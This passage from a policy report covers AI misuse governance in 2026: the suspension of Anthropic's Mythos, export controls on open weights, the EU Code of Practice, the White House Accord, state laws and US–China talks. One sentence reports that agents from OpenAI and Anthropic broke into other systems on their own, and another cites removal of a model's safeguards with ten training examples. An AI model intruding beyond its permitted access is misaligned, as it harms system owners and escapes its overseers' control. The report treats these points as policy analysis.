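2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find or obtain it?

The first question tests marginal risk, and based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on it. A scale like this would also be useful to officials, but the companies writing it sell the models it would be used to assess, so someone else should check the scores.

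### Trust, allies and universities

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The affair gave outside testers, as well as developers, a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. Amazon told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but a remark Amazon's chief executive made to officials still led to a shutdown that cut off Amazon's own staff.

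Some of the people who lost access were defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from people who repair software. For two weeks, until access was partly restored on 26 June, organisations in Glasswing could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

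Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos to return. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The article also describes Chinese open-weight models as an obvious alternative, because users can run them anywhere and no American official can cut them off. One 18-day shutdown probably didn't make many customers switch, but it gave foreign governments a good reason not to depend on a single supplier.

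Under the order, a Chinese or Canadian doctoral student at a Boston university could still publish fundamental research freely but could not use Fable 5 for that research. Foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so a laboratory could hardly have kept the model for its American members without splitting its team. The practical harm in June was probably small, since Anthropic's older models were still available. A longer order would do much more harm to projects that depend on one model, because switching models halfway through an experiment changes what it measures.

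An article in the National Law Review advises companies to trace every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, because foreign employees might be using the model without knowing it. Rozenshtein adds that controls on the weights themselves could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the weakness that worried the government.

### What a predictable procedure needs

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear, fair law based on technical facts. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the state should stop a model than about whether it ever should.

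| Part of the procedure | What happened in June 2026 | What would make it predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No public threshold | A published test of severity that applies to every developer |
| Evidence | Spoken evidence, according to Anthropic | A written finding that independent technical staff have checked, with any secret parts shown to cleared company staff |
| Notice | 90 minutes | Several days when nobody is exploiting the weakness, hours in an emergency |
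| Duration | "Until further notice" | An end date, after which officials must justify the order again |
| Appeal | Private talks, and a customer's lawsuit | A quick hearing before someone outside the department |

Speed is the main argument against such a procedure. If attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals, the government can't wait for a hearing. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, so a mistaken order does less lasting damage than a mistaken release of weights. American courts already handle this problem with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side but which normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. Officials could have a similar power over models, but they would have to present their evidence before the order expired.

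Allowing appeals would require a change in the law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick relied on, exempts export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Legion LegalTech therefore argued that the department had exceeded its powers, which is harder to prove than a claim that it acted unreasonably.

Congress could close most of these gaps in one statute, and Rozenshtein thinks it will have to if Washington wants to be able to suspend models and later allow them again. Mayer Brown suggests that, until then, BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control in a category it keeps for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold, but could also use it to keep a model just below the limit. The department would need capable testers to apply the control, but its own testing centre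 had no permanent director that autumn.

### Export controls on open weights

In the summer and autumn of 2026, American officials also considered restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press reported that some suggested export controls and other measures against Chinese models in response to alleged copying from American ones. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and more than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in opposing broad restrictions. Export controls would be hard to apply to Chinese open models because American export law governs what leaves the United States, and a model that a company in Beijing has put online is already outside the country. Sanctions might deter American firms from hosting such a model, but they would not deter criminals from downloading it.

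Export controls could apply to an American developer before it publishes a model's weights. If such controls work "only at the right chokepoints", as Khawam argues, the moment before publication is the clearest one. The department would have to narrow the exclusion for published information, and officials would have to know what the model could do while its weights were still private. The government's testing plan wouldn't give them that information because it exempts open-weight models.

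The US government has tried to control published code before. In the 1990s it treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export, and researchers sued, arguing that code is speech. Courts partly agreed, and in 2000 the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code as long as they notified it. The argument may be weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody writes or reads as a message. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system anyway. When the government licenses speech, courts have required it to decide quickly, allow a prompt hearing before a judge and bear the burden of proof. These would be sensible safeguards for closed models too.

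A licence for weights would also end open release in practice. An essay in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of letting anyone download a model. Another Just Security article argues that universities and governments that can't build their own models would turn to Chinese ones. As with any decision to withhold weights, this objection is weaker for an American model that is well ahead of Chinese models.

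Export controls also don't address misuse by Americans. Under the June order, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving a fraudster in the United States if it had been able to confirm that he was a citizen, while its own Canadian engineers needed a licence.

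## Writing common rules: codes, accords and international bodies

Anthropic and the Commerce Department clashed in June 2026 partly because nobody had agreed beforehand on what to do about a weakness in a released model. Governments and companies have tried to settle such questions in advance through a European code of practice, a White House accord and American state laws. These rules differ in who helped write them, what they require of companies, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

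### How independent chairs drafted the European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details on how to do this, and the Code of Practice supplies them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

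The European Commission, the EU's executive, had 13 independent experts draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (World Internet Conference, 2025). They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

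The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models carry systemic risk. It contained no measurable targets (key performance indicators), and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version, strengthening the reporting commitments instead. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, but the chairs had merged several, so the lower number isn't evidence that they weakened the code. Leaving out the targets probably mattered more, because it gave companies more freedom and officials less to measure them against.

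Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The third draft also removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess, although civil society groups had wanted to keep it. Developers had a good reason to be heard separately, since they would have to carry out the rules and could explain which ones were impractical, but the people whom a model might harm had no comparable access.

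Academics had one advantage over civil society groups, because several of them helped draft the code. Industry didn't get everything it wanted either. The final code gives outside evaluators rights that companies might have preferred to avoid, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act.

The chairs had no power over what happened next, but in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, create a reporting channel for whistleblowers and review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. They also warned that nobody at the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had the job of following the latest developments in AI. Companies that signed the code still have a regular place in the discussion through a taskforce, chaired by the AI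 Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

### What the safety chapter requires

Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks. According to an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, two of these are mainly about misuse, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. The other two are harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

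The text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a company through the following steps:

1. *Set limits.* The company divides each risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company describes the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when it will reach the next one.
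2. *Test the model.* Suitable methods include human uplift studies and stand-ins for tests that would involve classified material. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
3. *Decide.* The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or somebody gets around its safeguards. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.
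4. *Report.* Before release, the company sends the AI Office its reasons, its test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
5. *Keep watching.* After release, it gives outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't hold up publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

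Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. According to a recital, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should reassure companies that fear liability, though an American court could still read the report.

The main weakness of this procedure is that the company chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. A developer could set its limits high enough that its next model passes easily. The AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it, but the office needs staff who understand the tests as well as the company does. The random examples help because officials can read the model's outputs and judge whether the company scored them sensibly.

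The code's examples of safeguards include vetted access and delaying the release of weights. One recital encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it sets no limit on how many legitimate questions a filter may block. A company that blocks every question on virology would meet the safety requirements more easily than one that tries to distinguish researchers from attackers.

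The duty to protect a model from theft ends when someone publishes the weights of a more capable model. This makes sense as a test of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a company may have to guard its leading model for only part of a year. The AI Office can't lengthen that period, because it depends on what other developers publish.

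### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The code therefore covers the developers of most of the leading closed models, but not three of the best-known developers that have published open weights.

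Those three still have to obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

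Signing the code doesn't give a company immunity. By its own terms, the code is a guide to showing compliance, and following it isn't conclusive evidence. Signing does give companies an accepted way to show that they comply, while a non-signatory like Meta has to make its own case. The arrangement could work against safety if the Commission relied on signatures to decide whom to investigate. The chairs thought the Commission's AI safety unit was too small to examine every company closely.

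The code's reach also depends on how the Commission defines systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. Without an update, the AI Office could receive far more reports than it can read, many of them about models that are no longer near the frontier.

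### The exemptions for research and open source

The AI Act exempts models that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a model that designs toxins and use it for its own experiments without reporting anything under the Act, although laws on biological safety still apply. Offering the model to the public normally ends the exemption, and making it available for download can count as putting it on the market. The Act also leaves out AI for military, defence and national security purposes, including some of the most obvious dual-use work.

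Under the open-source exemption, developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the standard technical documentation, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Some open-weight models don't qualify because their licences restrict what users may do with them.

These limits are sensible for the largest models, but they miss some dangerous changes to smaller ones. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The main measure of significance is the computing power used, and removing a safeguard takes almost none. Criminals would ignore these duties anyway, but companies and volunteers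 who publish unlocked versions of models don't have any under this part of the law.

The guidelines also focus on models that generate language or turn text into pictures or video. A model like Evo 2, which writes DNA, probably falls outside this definition however much computing power its developers used. Under the code, chatbot makers should test for biological risks, but the specialised tools that biologists worry about are mostly left to the voluntary commitments and data controls described earlier.

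### The White House Accord

The American government chose a much lighter method. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. The one-page text isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

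Each company promises four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor its models for risks such as hacking and assistance with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator tests them, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other people's systems on their own, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently done.

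The layers resemble parts of the European code, but they don't include the code's requirement to stop if a risk is unacceptable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended, even if the company designed them to do very little. The auditor's report goes to the board, with no duty to send it to the government or the public.

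The government and the companies were the only parties to the accord, and no academic or civil society group signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. The signatories' next task is to meet regularly and write industry standards, which again leaves the work to the companies that will have to follow them.

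So far the results are mostly organisational. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, officials have met them to follow up, and Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord also gave agencies 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will find anything, or whether a company would delay a profitable model because of their findings.

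The accord could still gain legal force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have already paid for auditors may support a law that makes their competitors pay for them too. American regulators can also act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face legal trouble for the claim, but not for lacking an auditor.

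### State laws and a comparison

American states have gone further than the accord, though not as far as the EU. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has adopted its own law for frontier developers. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Academics clearly influenced California's law. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice that shaped the new law. Industry's influence is easier to see in New York, where the legislature passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million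 for repeat violations, before the governor negotiated them down and brought the law closer to California's. Neither state requires developers to get a license from officials before releasing a model.

The results of the three methods are easier to compare side by side:

| | EU code and AI Act | White House Accord | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a seat | Independent chairs and nearly 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for developers | Six companies and the White House | Legislators and governors, with lobbying by companies and, in California, advice from academics |
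| What is binding | The Act's duties; the code is one way to meet them | Nothing | Publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents |
| Who checks | The AI Office and outside evaluators | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | State officials |
| What happens on breach | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; the Commission can take a model off the market | No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |

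The European system looks strongest in the table, which compares powers rather than results. The Commission has been able to use its main powers only since August 2026. The state laws require less, but compliance is easier to check because an official can see immediately whether a company has published its safety plan. The accord took the least time, whereas the EU took about nine months just to write its code. The accord also covers American models that customers use everywhere.

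### Institutes that test together

Each of these rules applies only within its own jurisdiction, so governments have also tried to cooperate internationally. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, officials from the countries with AI safety institutes agreed to build a network, which did not include China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members at the time as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office.

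The network's most useful work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers measured the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, including their ability to hack. The testers learned that small differences in method can change a score, so two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions. Countries would therefore have to agree on how to measure a threshold before they could rely on it in an international rule.

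Llama 3.1 was an open-weight model, which made cooperation easier because every institute could download it without asking Meta or handling trade secrets. Joint tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models are much harder, because developers, intelligence agencies and governments all have to agree to share the results. The American and British institutes managed such a test on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but both had agreements with the company and their countries already shared secrets. A network with a dozen members couldn't easily build the same trust among all of them.

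The institutes also can't make their governments act. The network has produced shared methods but no joint decisions about which models to release. The methods are valuable and probably the right place to begin, but a developer that rejects the results faces no consequences.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Government leaders first met on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risk of serious harm, including from deliberate misuse in biology and cybersecurity. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

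The companies' promise is the summits' clearest practical result. Gomes notes that the number of companies publishing such frameworks more than doubled during 2025. The European code then allowed the Commission to inspect them. But the companies set their own limits, and the summits had no way to check whether companies kept to them.

The later summits moved away from this subject. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused more on economic development and wider access to AI. Poorer countries had good reasons to want this change, since the earlier meetings mostly discussed dangers from models that only rich countries and China could build. The drawback is that no regular meeting of leaders now concentrates on misuse.

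### A report by scientists

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments can comment, but the experts decide the report's content. It summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which probably explains why countries that disagree about regulation can support the same document.

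The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They give officials from small countries the kind of evidence summary that officials in Washington or Beijing can get from their own specialists. On misuse, the report is useful partly because it is cautious about claims of how much AI helps people cause harm.

AI research moves faster than the yearly International AI Safety Report, so Yoshua Bengio's team published shorter updates between the first two editions. The report also relies largely on published evidence, while companies and intelligence agencies keep some of the most important results secret. If companies don't publish their tests of a model's hacking or biological abilities, the panel can only summarise what outsiders have learned.

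### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the companies most likely to create or spread dangerous capabilities. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI", and the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" where China said "in November". Neither statement defined what counts as an incident.

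On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had prepared the dialogue.

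Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. The two governments had put a narrower promise in writing in 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

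The talks between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls American companies' technical lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

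A channel for reporting incidents can be useful even between rivals that barely trust each other. If Chinese researchers discovered that a widely downloaded model gives working instructions for attacking power stations, they could warn Washington without revealing anything about their own closed models, and American officials could tell electricity companies what to repair. Washington would also gain from warning Beijing, since criminals can use a model against either country. However, each government would have to believe that the other's warnings weren't meant to mislead it, and agencies on both sides would want to exploit some flaws before reporting them. Starting with incidents that involve criminals or terrorists would avoid the worst of these conflicts.

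### One country's open models

An agreement to delay publishing the weights of dangerous models helps only until somebody outside it publishes an equally capable one. If $A$ is the group of countries that agree, and developers in another country $j$ will publish a matching model after $L_j$ months, the time gained is

$$G = \min_{j \notin A} L_j$$

Suppose an American company has the best model, and Chinese developers could publish an equally good one in 4 months, European developers in 9, and everyone else in 18. The 4-month figure is close to current estimates for the best open models, but the others are only examples.

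| Who agrees to hold back | Months gained |
|---|---|
| United States only | 4 |
| United States and EU | 4 |
| United States and China | 9 |
| United States, China and EU | 18 |

Extending an American rule to Europe gains nothing while Chinese developers keep publishing model weights, but Europe's participation is much more valuable once China has joined. The example assumes that the rule doesn't slow research in the other countries, though it might, since developers learn from each other's published models. The example also covers only weights. European fines for failing to report an incident or protect users of a closed model are worthwhile whatever China does.

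Even if China agreed to limit the publication of model weights, an American company could publish a dangerous model if the United States kept exempting open-weight models from government testing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to act. Chinese companies have also won users and influence abroad by publishing their weights, so Beijing would see it as protection for American business if a limit stopped this but left closed American services untouched.

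In 2024 Belfield proposed a stronger arrangement, modelled on nuclear controls. An international agency would check that countries supervise the training of the most powerful models, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. His argument rests on how few companies are involved in making AI chips. The nuclear goods he examined have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could also require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights.

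The proposal depends on leading models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. Gomes's account of DeepSeek R1 suggests that this condition is already weakening. A Chinese company produced the open-weight model under American chip restrictions, and it was claimed to rival leading closed models. The United States has also used much of its leverage by restricting chip sales and, since November, remote access without asking China for inspections in return. It would therefore have to offer to relax some of those restrictions to make the bargain attractive.
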